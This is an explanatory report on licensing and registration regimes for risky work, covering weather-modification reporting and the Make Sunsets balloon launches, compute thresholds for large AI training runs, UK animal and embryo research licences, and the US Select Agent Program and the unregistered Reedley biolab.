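# Licensing and Registration of High-Risk Research and Large AI Training Runs

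## What a licence does and what a register does

Governments can use licensing or registration to deal with dangerous work before it begins. Licensing bars anyone from starting until an authority agrees, while registration lets people start without permission but requires them to put a name, a place or a project on an official list. Governments apply such rules to research on human embryos, to laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens and, since 2023, to the training of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models. Lawmakers and others who propose such rules often use the two words loosely, but the difference determines what an official can do about a worrying project.

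### Four instruments

A *licence* is permission that someone must get before starting an activity and that an authority can refuse, limit or withdraw. *Registration* is a duty to enter a person, site, experiment, model or company on an authority's list; by itself, it gives the authority no power to refuse. *Notification* is a duty to tell an authority about a particular event or project, before or after it happens. An *attestation* is a signed statement that work falls inside or outside a rule, with penalties if the statement is false.

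| Instrument | What the authority knows | Can it refuse? | Can it attach conditions? | Can it withdraw consent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | What the applicant discloses, before the work starts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Registration | That the person, site or project exists | No | No | No |
| Notification | That one event or project will happen, or has happened | No | No | No |
| Attestation | Only what the signer claims | No | No | No, but it can seek penalties for a false claim |

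An official who finds something alarming in a register can act on it only if another law gives them the power. Statutes also mix up the two terms. If an official can reject an application to register, or close a laboratory by removing it from the register, the scheme works as a licence even if the statute calls it registration.

A government can attach any of these duties to different things:

- a person, as when a medical board licenses a doctor;
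- a site, such as a data centre;
- a material, such as a *select agent*, a pathogen or toxin on the US list whose possession requires registration;
- an experiment, such as the marine carbon dioxide removal project for which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a permit, according to EPA's *Government Action*, a web page of July 2025;
- a model, before its release to the public;
- a company, before it develops anything.

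In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) compares licensing several stages of AI development with licensing only the release, using Microsoft and OpenAI as the example. Microsoft would need a licence for its data centre, and OpenAI would need a second to train a model there and a third to offer the finished model to customers. The regulator could require secure hardware under the first licence, periodic tests for dangerous capabilities during training under the second, and monitoring of the model's inputs and outputs under the third. A single licence at release would be simpler, and the regulator could still make it depend on how the company had trained the model. But Smith worries that some harm comes earlier, since a rival state could steal the model from a badly secured data centre before anyone applies to release it.

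### Notice without permission: the Weather Modification Reporting Act

The US Weather Modification Reporting Act of 1972 requires operators to report their activities but not to get permission for them. Under the text in the United States Code, *Weather Modification Activities or Attempts; Reporting Requirement* (2011), nobody may try to modify the weather in the United States "unless he submits" reports to the Secretary of Commerce. An operator meets this condition by filing the reports, and no official has to reply. The Act gives officials no power to refuse, restrict or halt an activity.

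The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Commerce Department, keeps the register. Its rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), require a first report at least 10 days before work starts. The operator must give the dates, the purpose, the names of those responsible, a map, and a description of the equipment and substances. A final report with the amounts released is due within 45 days after the work ends, and any change of plan requires a further letter. The rules expressly cover gases and aerosols released to alter the exchange of solar radiation. They exempt fans that protect crops from frost and religious ceremonies intended to change the weather.

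The Secretary has strong powers to obtain information. He can subpoena testimony and records and inspect premises, and a federal court can punish a refusal as contempt. The penalty for failing to report is weaker. It is a fine of up to $10,000 on conviction, and it applies only to a knowing and willful violation.

Make Sunsets, an American company that Luke Iseman and Andrew Song founded in 2022, launches balloons filled with sulphur dioxide, which forms reflective particles in the stratosphere. It sells "cooling credits" based on its own estimates of the effect. The technique is a form of *solar geoengineering*, the attempt to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. NOAA's rules cover such releases, so the company must notify the agency at least ten days before a launch in the United States, but it does not need the agency's consent.

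EPA then tried another statute, the Clean Air Act. On 15 April 2025, it announced that it had demanded information from the company under section 114, with 30 days to answer (EPA, 2025). The company's website already listed more than 124 deployments, but EPA said it was unclear where the company launched its balloons and where the sulphur dioxide came from. EPA also wrongly said in the announcement that Mexico had banned the company. Mexico had announced plans for a ban in January 2023, and EPA later corrected the mistake, as Inside Climate News noted in *As EPA Rolls Back Regulations for Large Industrial Polluters*.

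Three months after the demand, EPA put the company's reported releases at about 0.1 tons. It was still reviewing whether it could halt the launches under its existing powers or would need a new one from Congress. In 2026 EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, told reporters that a larger release would be a clearer case of a potential Clean Air Act violation, according to The Lion's *'Terrible idea'*. On 2 December 2026, Green Prophet's *What happened to Make Sunsets?* found the company still in business and no public federal order to shut it down.

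EPA looked for a power to stop the launches, although an agency might reasonably ignore a tenth of a ton of sulphur dioxide. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo put about 20 million tons into the stratosphere, according to EPA's *Frequent Questions*. The tiny quantities therefore seem a weaker explanation for the lack of an order than EPA's limited powers, because the power it could use at once only let it ask questions.

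A register can at least keep the authority informed, but this one did so badly. *Weather Modification* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined a sample of 111 files from NOAA's database. It estimated that 78 percent of initial reports had at least one error and that about a third lacked the map. Four of the ten states with recent activity had publicly reported projects that were missing from the database. NOAA officials told the auditors that they do not search for unreported work and have never imposed a fine. They asked one unnamed solar geoengineering operator for late reports, but only after outsiders revealed the launches. The operator had not known that the Act applied. Some EPA officials learned of NOAA's database only while preparing their own demand for information.

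NOAA agreed with the auditors' recommendations but asked for one correction, that the audit describe the agency as overseeing weather modification reporting, not weather modification itself. Licensing happens at the state level. All ten states with reported activity require some form of approval beforehand, though none has rules written specifically for solar geoengineering.

### Two questions, and a condition

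The value of any such regime against a particular piece of work depends on whether the authority would have learned of the work in time and whether it could have stopped it. "In time" means before an irreversible step, such as a release into the air, the birth of a child or the theft of a model. Stopping the work requires both a legal power and an official able to use it that day.

For Make Sunsets, a properly filed report would have given NOAA ten days' notice, but NOAA could only have passed on a warning. The city of Alameda, California, by contrast, had the power to stop an experiment but no reliable way of hearing about it. In April 2024, a team led by the University of Washington began spraying saltwater aerosol there from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier, as part of research into making clouds more reflective. City officials shut the experiment down after 20 minutes, according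 to EPA, and the city council voted in June to block a restart. The mayor said she first learned of the experiment from media reports.

Registers and licences both depend on people coming forward. A simple condition from the economics of law enforcement describes when a calculating person will do so:

*p* × *F* > *g*

Here *p* is the chance that the authority detects and punishes the violation, *F* is the penalty and *g* is the gain from not complying. The product on the left must be larger.

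When an operator only has to give notice, *g* is small. It consists of the time needed to fill in a form, plus any value the operator places on secrecy. A modest fine can outweigh that if *p* is more than trivial. NOAA has issued no fines, so *p* has been close to zero.

A licence changes the incentive to comply, because someone who expects a refusal gains the whole value of the activity by not applying. Make Sunsets took in $10,328 in November 2026, according to company figures reported by Green Prophet that have not been independently audited. Suppose, roughly, that a month's closure would cost the company that amount. The Act's maximum fine of $10,000 would then be too small to deter it, even if punishment were certain. If the chance of punishment were one in ten, the penalty for a month of launches would have to exceed $103,280. By GAO's count, some states that have banned weather modification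 set fines of up to $100,000 per violation, so the maximum fines for two violations in a month would exceed that threshold.

Deterrence depends on what the person believes. For someone who is sure of escaping detection, *p* is zero and no fine is large enough. For someone convinced that the work must go ahead whatever happens to them, *g* has no upper limit. Raising a fine beyond what the offender owns also adds little deterrence. Make Sunsets had $527,318 in cash at the start of December 2026, and a fine of ten times that sum would deter it little more than one that took everything. People who have never heard of the duty don't weigh the penalty at all, and they commit no offence under the weather Act, which punishes only knowing and willful violations.

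To reach people like these, an authority needs information from somebody else or control over something they cannot do without. NOAA's rules go a small way towards this. Sellers who know a customer will use their equipment or materials to modify the weather must record who bought them, how much and when, and keep the record for at least three years.

### Measuring a training run

Every register needs a rule about who has to file. The weather Act's rule depends on intention, so a company that releases a few grams of sulphur dioxide to cool the planet must report it, but a power station that emits the gas as waste does not. Several AI laws instead use the amount of computation in a training run. A *training run* is the computation that produces an AI model from data, and its size is measured in *FLOP*, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. *The Role of Compute Thresholds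 for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. A *compute threshold* is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies, and a *frontier developer* is a company that trains models above the relevant law's threshold.

Two figures give a good estimate of the total. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model that training sets. The other is the number of tokens, the words and fragments of words in the training text. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter: two to produce the model's prediction and about four to work out how each parameter should change. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

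6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The result is above the 10²⁵ threshold in the European Union's AI Act but below the 10²⁶ threshold in the US reporting rule of 2023, so a training run can be covered by one and not the other.

A developer can calculate a training run's computation before it starts, and an inspector can check the figure afterwards. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* rests much of its case for thresholds on these two checks, neither of which is possible with a developer's intentions. The total does depend on what is counted. Most estimates cover only the final run of the main training stage, whereas the EU's AI Act also counts computation used to generate artificial training data and to refine the model later.

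The number is also an imperfect guide to danger, and it becomes less accurate with age. Research cited in the article found that every nine months, better algorithms improve language models as much as doubling the computing budget would. At that rate, a developer could match Llama 3.1 405B eighteen months later with a quarter of the computation, about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and stay below even the European threshold. The article therefore treats a threshold as a filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, and recommends that any law containing one include a way to update it.

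## Britain's licences for embryo and animal research

Britain licenses experiments on live animals under the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 and research on human embryos under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990. The 1986 Act also requires each person who carries out a procedure on an animal to hold a licence, and 13,311 people held one at the end of 2024.

### Three licences for one experiment

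The Animals in Science Regulation Unit (ASRU), part of the Home Office, regulates animal research in England, Scotland and Wales. Its annual report for 2024 describes the rules, which cover any *regulated procedure*, broadly one that could cause a protected animal pain, suffering, distress or lasting harm. Such a procedure normally needs separate licences for the person carrying it out, the project and the place.

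A personal licence states which procedures its holder may carry out and on which types of animal. In 2024 ASRU recorded a breach by a licence holder who carried out a procedure on 13 guinea pigs, a species the licence did not cover. Applicants must first complete training, and new holders work under supervision until they have shown they are competent. The annual fee was £329 in 2024–25.

An establishment licence covers a site, such as a university or a drug company, and specifies what staff may do in each room. The holder must appoint a vet and other named people to oversee animal care, staff training and compliance with the Act. Firms that breed or supply certain species for research also need one. ASRU had 134 licensed establishments at the end of 2024.

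The project licence takes the most work to obtain. NC3Rs' *Rethinking the project licence application and assessment process to maximise 3Rs impacts* (2026), a review that the Home Office commissioned from the national centre for alternatives to animal experiments, describes the application form. Applicants give the scientific background, their own experience and their funding. They then set out each protocol step by step, including the suffering they expect, the most they will allow and what will happen to the animals afterwards. They must also explain why they cannot replace the animals with another method, use fewer of them or hurt them less. These duties are called replacement, reduction and refinement, or the *3Rs*.

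The establishment's own ethics body reviews the draft before it goes to ASRU. Once the project is under way, the licence holder must report any breach of the suffering limits or other controls as soon as possible. Each January the holder sends the Home Office a count of the animals used and the severity of what each experienced, according to the Royal Veterinary College's guide *Introduction to A(SP)A and 2025 Facts and Figures*.

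The University of Cambridge's project licence *Ageing and therapy in mouse models for neurodegenerative diseases* (2021) covered work on mice with Parkinson's and Alzheimer's disease from 2 February 2021 to 2 February 2026, and required a retrospective assessment within six months of its expiry. Five years seems to be the usual term, since ASRU granted 2,397 project licences from 2020 to 2024 and had 2,315 in force at the end of that period.

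### Weighing harm against benefit

An ASRU inspector decides whether a project's likely benefits justify the harm to the animals. The inspector considers the 3Rs first, because avoidable suffering is unjustified however valuable the research. The inspector then weighs the remaining harm against what the project might achieve and how likely it is to succeed. This step depends on judgement, because there is no formula for comparing animal suffering with medical knowledge.

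The Home Office has changed that judgement for cosmetics testing. For decades it refused licences on the ground that such products did not justify the pain. In 2019 it began granting them again without announcing the change, as Gibson (2026) recounts in *Upper Tribunal says secrecy around UK animal experiments is unlawful*, written for the campaign group Cruelty Free International. When the group asked to see the assessments, the Home Office refused under section 24 of the 1986 Act, which bars officials from disclosing what researchers tell them in confidence. The public normally sees only a short non-technical summary of each project.

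Gibson reports that three judges of the Upper Tribunal ruled in 2026 that this blanket secrecy breached the right to freedom of expression. The ruling has not yet led to the documents' release, and the group expects the case to go to the Court of Appeal. The dispute shows a weakness of discretionary licensing. Officials can reverse their view of what is worth permitting, and outsiders have little way to check why.

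### What an embryo licence requires

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) oversees all research on human embryos in the United Kingdom. A licence covers one project at stated premises for up to three years. It names a *person responsible*, who supervises the work and is accountable for everyone else who does it. That person must have relevant qualifications, at least two years' practical experience and a suitable character. Unlike animal researchers, other team members do not each need a licence.

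A committee of HFEA members decides on applications. It must be satisfied that the project needs human embryos, that the number of embryos is justified and that the premises are suitable. The work must also be necessary or desirable for a purpose listed in the Act, such as treating serious disease, understanding how embryos develop or treating infertility.

No licence can authorise keeping or using an embryo beyond 14 days after its creation, or beyond the appearance of the *primitive streak* if that comes sooner. The streak is a line of cells that marks where the body's main axis will form. In an answer reproduced in UKPOL's *Lord Alton of Liverpool* (2016), the health minister Lord Prior told Parliament that the Act permits scientists to edit an embryo's genes only for research. Placing an edited embryo in a woman is illegal.

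Under section 41 of the Act, anyone who keeps or uses an embryo without a licence faces up to two years in prison. The maximum is ten years for placing an altered embryo in a woman or keeping an embryo past the limit.

### Kathy Niakan's application

In September 2015 Kathy Niakan, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, submitted Britain's first request to edit the genomes of human embryos, according to the Academy of Medical Sciences' *HFEA decides in favour of genetic editing application*. Scientists had been able to seek such a licence since October 2009, as HFEA's *Genome editing* (2017) notes. Niakan asked HFEA to renew the licence for a project that had been running since 2005 and to add gene editing to it, so she did not need a new licence.

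She wanted to know which genes an embryo needs in its first days. Her team had found genes that were active in human embryos but not in mouse embryos, so studying mice could not fully answer the question. She planned to use CRISPR-Cas9, in which a strand of RNA guides an enzyme to a chosen point in the DNA. The enzyme cuts the DNA there, and the cell's repair of the cut often disables the gene. Her first target would be OCT4, which mouse embryos need to form the cells that become the body. She would refine the method in stem cells before trying it on embryos donated by fertility patients.

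HFEA's *Licence Committee* (2016), which contains the committee's minutes and the inspectors' report, records that two inspectors visited on 20 October 2015. They checked the laboratory's records of how long it kept each embryo, its consent procedures and its use of past donations. Over three years the project had received 736 embryos and thawed 367, of which 118 were good enough to use. The inspectors also noticed that an incubator for the new work was in a shared room and had no lock. Niakan agreed not to use it until it had one.

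The HFEA sent the application to two scientific reviewers. One did not support it at first, doubting that Niakan could get enough embryos at the single-cell stage. The other asked whether the design used as few embryos as possible, and later suggested a technique that reduces a gene's activity without cutting the gene. Niakan replied with a plan in stages, which gave the number of embryos for each stage and made each one depend on the results of the last. The committee accepted that CRISPR-Cas9 was probably the better tool. It considered the supply of embryos a question of feasibility that had no bearing on whether to renew the licence.

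Ethics approval caused more difficulty because HFEA expected evidence of it, but the research ethics committee had told Niakan to wait for HFEA's decision before applying. After several discussions, the ethics committee agreed to consider her application, which it received on 11 December. It had not decided when HFEA's committee met on 14 January 2016. On legal advice, the HFEA members renewed the licence for three years and barred the new work until HFEA had received and acknowledged evidence of ethics approval. The existing research could continue in the meantime. The public heard of the decision on 1 February, according to Medical Xpress' *Britain allows first genetic modification of embryos* (2016).

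Niakan had told the officials what she planned, so they knew about the experiment before it began and could still change how it would proceed.

### Breaches, and who reported them

The Animals in Science Regulation Unit confirmed and closed 146 breaches in 2024, at 45 establishments. In 68 cases someone broke the terms of the project licence, for example by taking too much blood or keeping an animal past the permitted age. Another 54 involved inadequate care, such as leaving a mouse with its tail trapped by a cage lid for about 20 hours. Staff failed to provide food or water in nine cases, and in 11 they lacked the right personal licence. The remaining four involved unauthorised rooms and poor records.

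The cases involved 22,204 animals, but a boiler fault at one site accounted for 15,577 of them. ASRU judged that 189 animals had suffered more than brief, mild harm because of a breach, down from 553 in 2023.

Nearly all the information came from the laboratories themselves:

| How the breach came to light | Cases closed in 2024 |
|---|---|
| The establishment reported a possible breach | 101 |
| The project's holder filed the compulsory report of a breached limit or control | 36 |
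| ASRU found it during an audit | 4 |
| ASRU's licensing staff found it | 3 |
| ASRU's advice staff found it | 1 |
| It emerged from the annual return of procedures | 1 |

The first two rows make up 94 percent of the total. ASRU also investigates allegations, including those from whistleblowers, but its breakdown has no entry for complaints.

The sanctions were mild. In 110 of the 146 cases, the only remedy was advice from an inspector. One of these cases involved 3,817 mice and a project that had exceeded its permitted number of animals. ASRU also issued two notices ordering specific corrections and 36 letters of reprimand, which it can use as evidence if the recipient commits another breach within five years. Its list of remedies for the year contains no suspensions, revocations or prosecutions, although the Act allows all three. Animal Aid, another campaign group, claims in *Non compliances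 reported in the Animals in Science Regulation Unit* that nobody has ever been prosecuted for harming a laboratory animal.

Campaigners object that a regulator so reliant on self-reporting must miss many breaches. Cruelty Free International's *Over 22,000 animals suffer in UK laboratory law breaches* reports that ASRU audited 68 establishments in 2024 but found only 3 percent of the breaches that way. The group's *Huge increase in reported number of animals harmed* puts the 2023 figure at 1 percent. A typical audit lasts a day, and only ten of the 68 were unannounced. ASRU stopped assigning inspectors to particular establishments in July 2021.

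ASRU replies that self-reporting is a sign that a laboratory is trying to comply. A laboratory that reports its own minor breach can expect advice, but ASRU treats dishonesty and attempts to evade responsibility as reasons for a harsher remedy. This leniency may help, since laboratories would probably report fewer breaches if honest reports brought heavy penalties.

The published numbers cannot settle the argument, because auditors might find only four breaches either if laboratories report nearly everything or if audits miss nearly everything. A mouse that went without water over a weekend may show no sign of it by the time an inspector arrives. ASRU could learn more by visiting a random sample of sites without warning and counting how many of the breaches it found had already been reported. If laboratories had reported nine in ten, the campaigners would have much less reason to worry.

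Even a perfect audit would cover only licensed places. In one 2024 case an unlicensed person carried out a procedure on a mouse, but this happened inside the regulated system. Imperial College London's *FOI response IMPFOI-24-158, Instances of non-compliance* lists a similar event from 2019, when someone without personal licence authority took blood from animals and the university reported it. Someone experimenting on mice in a rented garage would have no compliance officer to report them. Similarly, an embryo researcher who never applied for a licence, such as one following He Jiankui's example of 2018, would not appear in a count of licensed projects.

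Control over the supply of embryos offers some protection against unlicensed research. Niakan's embryos came from two licensed fertility clinics, and researchers may obtain stored embryos only from centres that have an HFEA licence or an agreement with one that does. A rogue scientist would therefore probably need help from inside a clinic. The supply of laboratory animals is harder to control because, although suppliers of certain species for research need a licence, pet shops also sell mice.

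### Delay and paperwork

ASRU aims to assess a new project application within 40 working days, or 55 if it is complex. The same targets apply to revised applications, so a project that needs changes can take much longer than eight weeks. ASRU's annual report gives these targets but not actual decision times, and its table of applications lists licences granted but not refused, so it is hard to tell how much research the system delays or prevents.

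ASRU's inspectors appear to be under growing strain. Their number fell from 25 at the end of 2020 to 13 at the end of 2024, while the number of new project licences barely changed. ASRU's table lists 20.6 licences granted per inspector in 2020 and 57.7 in 2024, but the later figure appears to count only the inspectors who handle licensing. If all inspectors are counted in both years, the figure rises from 20.6 to about 33.

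Niakan's application took about four months from filing to decision. The wait delayed only the gene editing, which no British regulator had considered before. It did not interrupt her existing research, because the committee met ten weeks before her old licence expired. Four months seems a modest delay for the first review of such a request, though one unusually prominent case is weak evidence about other applications.

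The complaint about paperwork has better support. NC3Rs found that some animal project licences run to several hundred pages and repeat the same information in different sections. Applicants often have to give detail that is too general to be useful or too specific to stay accurate as the work develops. ASRU approved 905 amendments to project licences in 2024, almost twice the number of new licences. Overly specific licences can also turn small changes into breaches. In one of that year's 146 cases, staff applied hair-removal cream to 75 mice without authority.

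Inspectors do need some of that detail, because a licence that merely permitted "surgery on mice" would give them little to enforce. The review recommends describing each step by its effect on the animal, with less technical description, and leaving the planning of individual studies to documents that the laboratory keeps. NC3Rs made 12 recommendations and estimates that they would shorten a typical application by about a quarter. They would also put the main case for each project in a single section, which the Home Office would publish.

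### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 the government published a strategy for replacing animals in science, which promised to speed up the use of alternatives partly by reforming regulation, according to a peer's question in Parallel Parliament's *Animal Experiments* (2026). Most of the changes so far concern how the regulator, ASRU, works. By March 2026 it had finished reorganising its staff and drafted new guidance on weighing harm against benefit, according to the Animals in Science Committee's *Minutes of the 50th Meeting* (2026). Officials also planned to raise personal and establishment licence fees by 16 percent from 6 April, partly because fewer people and sites held licences. A review of how long licences should last was awaiting a decision from ministers.

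The Animals in Science Committee, which advises the Home Office, is also changing its role. It used to examine certain applications one by one before ASRU decided them, including those for severe procedures on dogs or monkeys. The committee argued in its *Thematic approach to project licence application review* that this took too much time and produced advice on only one licence at a time. It proposed reviewing similar projects in groups, and the Home Office accepted the plan in a document of the same title. The new method should produce advice that more laboratories can use, but it gives up some independent scrutiny of the most contentious experiments before they begin.

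Progress has been slower on audits, where campaigners most want change. ASRU had designed a revised audit programme, but it was still on hold in March 2026 while staff moved into their new roles. Officials gave no date for the first trials.

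## The US Select Agent Program and the unregistered laboratory in Reedley

The Federal Select Agent Program controls who in the United States may hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, including those that cause anthrax, plague and Ebola. A laboratory must register before it possesses, uses or transfers any of them. Officials can refuse an application and can suspend or revoke a registration they have granted, so registration works as a licence.

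The program's first rules covered only transfers between laboratories. They followed the case of Larry Wayne Harris, who bought plague bacteria by mail order in 1995. Congress extended the rules to possession after the terrorist attacks and anthrax letters of 2001, as Anderson-Samways and Acharya recount in *Catching bugs* (2023). Their study for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy describes how the program works and examines what people who want to regulate AI can learn from it.

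### Getting on the register

The list contains more than 80 agents. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) oversees those that threaten people, and the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) oversees those that threaten farming. Both apply stricter rules to Tier 1 agents, the ones that pose the greatest risk if misused. In 2016, about half of registered organisations had permission to work with them.

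Applicants name the agents they want to hold and appoint a *responsible official*, a staff member who makes sure the laboratory follows the rules. This person writes plans for securing the agents, protecting workers from infection and responding to emergencies, and tests the plans with exercises at least once a year.

The FBI conducts a *security risk assessment*, essentially a background check, on the responsible official and everyone who will work with an agent. It also assesses the organisation itself, unless it is a government agency or an accredited public university. In 2024 the program denied access to 18 people (Federal Select Agent Program, 2025).

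Inspectors visit the premises before CDC or APHIS issues a certificate, which lasts three years. A laboratory needs further permission to add another agent later. The process can be slow. A senior official at a high-containment laboratory told Anderson-Samways and Acharya that one of her researchers faced a year's wait.

A registered laboratory may send an agent only to another laboratory registered to hold it, and CDC or APHIS must approve the shipment first. Laboratories must also check their inventories and report any theft, loss or release. Hospital and other diagnostic laboratories that identify an agent in a patient's sample do not have to register if they follow the rules on what to do with it afterwards.

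### Experiments that need separate approval

A laboratory with a certificate still needs separate approval for some experiments. These include giving an agent resistance to a drug where this could make a disease harder to control, making DNA that carries genes for especially lethal toxins, and combining the viruses that cause SARS and COVID-19. The health or agriculture secretary, or an official acting for them, decides whether to approve each experiment.

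CDC received 113 requests between January 2014 and December 2021, according to figures that Anderson-Samways and Acharya cite. The agency found that only 20 involved a restricted experiment, and it refused eight of those because they could have compromised the control of disease in humans. These refusals are some of the best evidence that the program prevents dangerous work, because officials stopped specific experiments before they started. However, only nine of the 276 registered organisations had proposed or carried out a restricted experiment.

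### Inspections and penalties

The Federal Select Agent Program (2025) carried out 196 inspections in 2024. CDC did 119, APHIS did 24 and the two agencies did 53 together. For inspections in 2025, the program issued 164 final reports, taking an average of 19 business days for each.

Each laboratory gets at least one visit between renewals, often without warning. Researchers who analysed about 2,250 violations from 2014 and 2015 found that unannounced inspections revealed more high-risk violations. Two former CDC officials told Anderson-Samways and Acharya that laboratories can clean up, or even fudge their data, before a visit they know about. Britain's animal research regulator, by contrast, announced most of its audits in 2024.

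Laboratories with several serious or repeated violations have 30 days to correct them, or can agree to a longer plan with regular progress reports, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*. In urgent cases, officials can suspend work with one agent, in one room or by one scientist. They can also suspend or revoke a laboratory's whole registration, and did so to ten organisations between 2003 and 2016.

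The program imposed ten sanctions in 14 years, or fewer than one a year. Anderson-Samways and Acharya consider ten a reasonably high number because only about 300 organisations were registered in 2016, but this compares 14 years of sanctions with a single year's registrations. The figure also doesn't show how many serious violations inspectors missed.

Under section 175b of the federal criminal code, anyone who knowingly possesses a select agent without the required registration faces up to five years in prison. A 2002 law also allows civil fines of up to $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation, before adjustments for inflation.

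The Federal Select Agent Program's *Report to Congress* (2021) explains that Congress receives an annual count of thefts, losses and releases. The campaign group Judicial Watch obtained the report for 2018, when registered laboratories reported eight losses. The FBI found no link to a crime in any of them. The program also received 193 reports of releases, a category that includes workers' exposure to an agent, but none led to illness.

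Unregistered organisations submitted 127 of the 193 reports. Most were probably diagnostic laboratories that had found an agent in a patient's sample. Officials therefore learn about some events at unregistered organisations, but only when someone is willing to report them.

### The warehouse in Reedley

In December 2022, Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose coming through a hole in a warehouse wall. The building had been vacant for more than a decade. Inside she found women in lab coats, freezers full of vials and about 1,000 mice. Some of the vials were labelled with the names of diseases she recognised, such as HIV. The warehouse was across the street from a residential neighbourhood and a short walk from the high school.

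*Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab*, by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, is the fullest account of the case. It draws on sworn court filings, documents from the warehouse and interviews with local officials.

Harper referred the matter to Fresno County and the FBI. About two months later, according to local officials, the FBI told her it had closed its investigation because it believed there were no weapons of mass destruction on the property. When Harper went back, she found padlocks on most of the doors. The city then obtained an inspection warrant.

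On 16 March 2023, inspectors found blood and tissue samples, thousands of vials, 31 refrigerators and freezers, flammable chemicals and hundreds of boxes of faulty medical devices. Some vials were labelled in English, Mandarin or code, and many had no label. A vet later counted 773 live mice and 172 dead ones. She saw no immediate risk to people nearby, and in April she put down the live mice under a court order.

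Jia Bei Zhu, a Chinese citizen, ran the laboratory under the name David He, through the companies Universal Meditech and Prestige Biotech. A Canadian court had issued a warrant for his arrest after ordering him and others to pay 330 million Canadian dollars for stealing cattle-breeding technology. In the United States he sold COVID-19 tests he had imported from China and relabelled as American. The committee found no evidence that anyone was making tests in the warehouse, so the purpose of the vials and mice remains unexplained.

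CDC inspectors visited from 2 to 4 May. From the labels, they listed at least 20 potentially infectious agents, including HIV, dengue, tuberculosis and malaria. They reported no evidence of select agents. They thought the COVID-19 and tuberculosis samples looked like diagnostic specimens, not cultures.

### Missing licences and limited powers

Neither of Zhu's companies appeared on California's list of licensed laboratories or its register of medical waste producers. They had never hired a licensed medical waste company, and one worker said he had been told to throw dead mice into a dumpster. A company representative told the city that the mice were worth up to a million dollars, but she did not produce a licence to keep or experiment on them, despite repeated requests.

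Zhu had not registered with the Select Agent Program either, but if the CDC was right about the lab's contents, he did not have to. A private company can keep samples of HIV, tuberculosis and malaria without telling the program. In 2023, before the 2026 US policy on high-risk life sciences research, the federal government oversaw privately funded pathogen research only if it involved select agents.

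CDC also enforces the permit rules for importing infectious material. Its inspectors found no shipping records and said they had too little evidence of a violation. The committee later went through the documents in the warehouse and found what it considered evidence of illegal imports.

Several authorities had some power over the site, but the powers covered different things:

| Authority | When it became involved | What it could do |
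|---|---|---|
| City of Reedley | December 2022 | Enforce building rules and, with court orders, enter the site and destroy its contents |
| FBI | After Harper's first visit | Investigate crimes; it closed its inquiry after about two months |
| Fresno County | After Harper's first visit; inspected on 21 April 2023 | Inspect for health hazards and, with a court order, remove them |
| California Department of Public Health | Inspected on 1 and 2 May 2023 | Inspect the site and enforce state rules on laboratories and medical waste |
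| CDC | Inspected from 2 May 2023 | Enforce the rules on select agents and imports |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Met Zhu in May 2023 | Act against illegal medical tests |

The city closed the laboratory using building rules and a court's power to remove a public nuisance, neither of which depended on what was in the vials. By August 2023, local officials had disposed of about 104 tons of general waste and 448 gallons of medical and biological waste.

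Local officials had struggled to get federal help. They say that CDC refused to speak to them and sometimes hung up. According to the committee, CDC responded only after the local congressman, Jim Costa, intervened. Its inspectors arrived almost seven weeks after the city's search. During that time, people at the site could have moved or destroyed samples. Zhu asked to take them away using a company with no licence to transport them, but the city refused.

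### The argument over testing

CDC did not test any of the vials, even though local officials offered to pay. A CDC official wrote that there was no urgent need, because most of the material the agency could identify was outside its authority or posed no serious threat to public health.

Reedley's city manager, Nicole Zieba, asked whether a terrorist could escape CDC's powers by taking the label off a vial of deadly virus. Local officials say a CDC official answered that the agency would have no authority to test it. The House Select Committee on the CCP argues that this was wrong and points out that CDC tested unlabelled material during the 2001 anthrax attacks. CDC disputed the committee's criticism, and the committee replied that a court order had also given the agency authority to investigate, according to Newsweek (2023).

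In July, while the city was emptying the building, local officials reported finding a freezer labelled "Ebola" with sealed silver bags inside. They emailed CDC on the afternoon of 6 July. By the time CDC replied the next morning, the local officials had destroyed the contents. They had no photograph of the label, and the CDC official did not recall seeing one.

Ebola virus is a select agent, so knowingly holding it without registration would have been a crime. The committee treats the label as a sign that Zhu may have had the virus. But it also criticises CDC for trusting the labels on other samples, and the same caution applies here, because only a test could have shown whether the virus was present.

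CDC reported that American laboratories had supplied many of the pathogens, so checks by suppliers might be another way to find someone like Zhu. The committee notes that Americans must show photo identification to buy cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine, which is used to make methamphetamine, and that the seller must keep a record. No such rule applies to pathogens outside the select agent list. An identity check alone might not have stopped Zhu, who had false documents in the name of David He. A rule that suppliers must confirm the buyer's laboratory licence would have been harder for him to evade, because neither of his companies had one.

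### Fresno, Las Vegas and the trial

Zhu had run a similar laboratory in Fresno. In 2022 one of his customers sued Universal Meditech, and a court ordered an inspection of the premises, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reedley biolab operator convicted* (2026). Inspectors found pathogens and toxins in juice and soda containers inside refrigerators, according to KTNV's *Man with ties to Las Vegas biolab found guilty*. Prosecutors say Zhu tried to escape the lawsuit by moving to Reedley and changing the company's name. The House report also mentions a fire and a threat of eviction.

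In January 2026, more than two years after Zhu's arrest, Las Vegas police found another suspected laboratory in the garage of a short-term rental. Its contents closely resembled those in Reedley, according to World Journal's *非製造生化武器 加州恐怖實驗室中國負責人被定這罪*, a Chinese-language news report. A company registered to David He owned the rental, and someone who had worked there tipped off investigators. The House report had reproduced a $625 receipt for setting up a "Nevada holding company", but it is unclear whether this was the same company.

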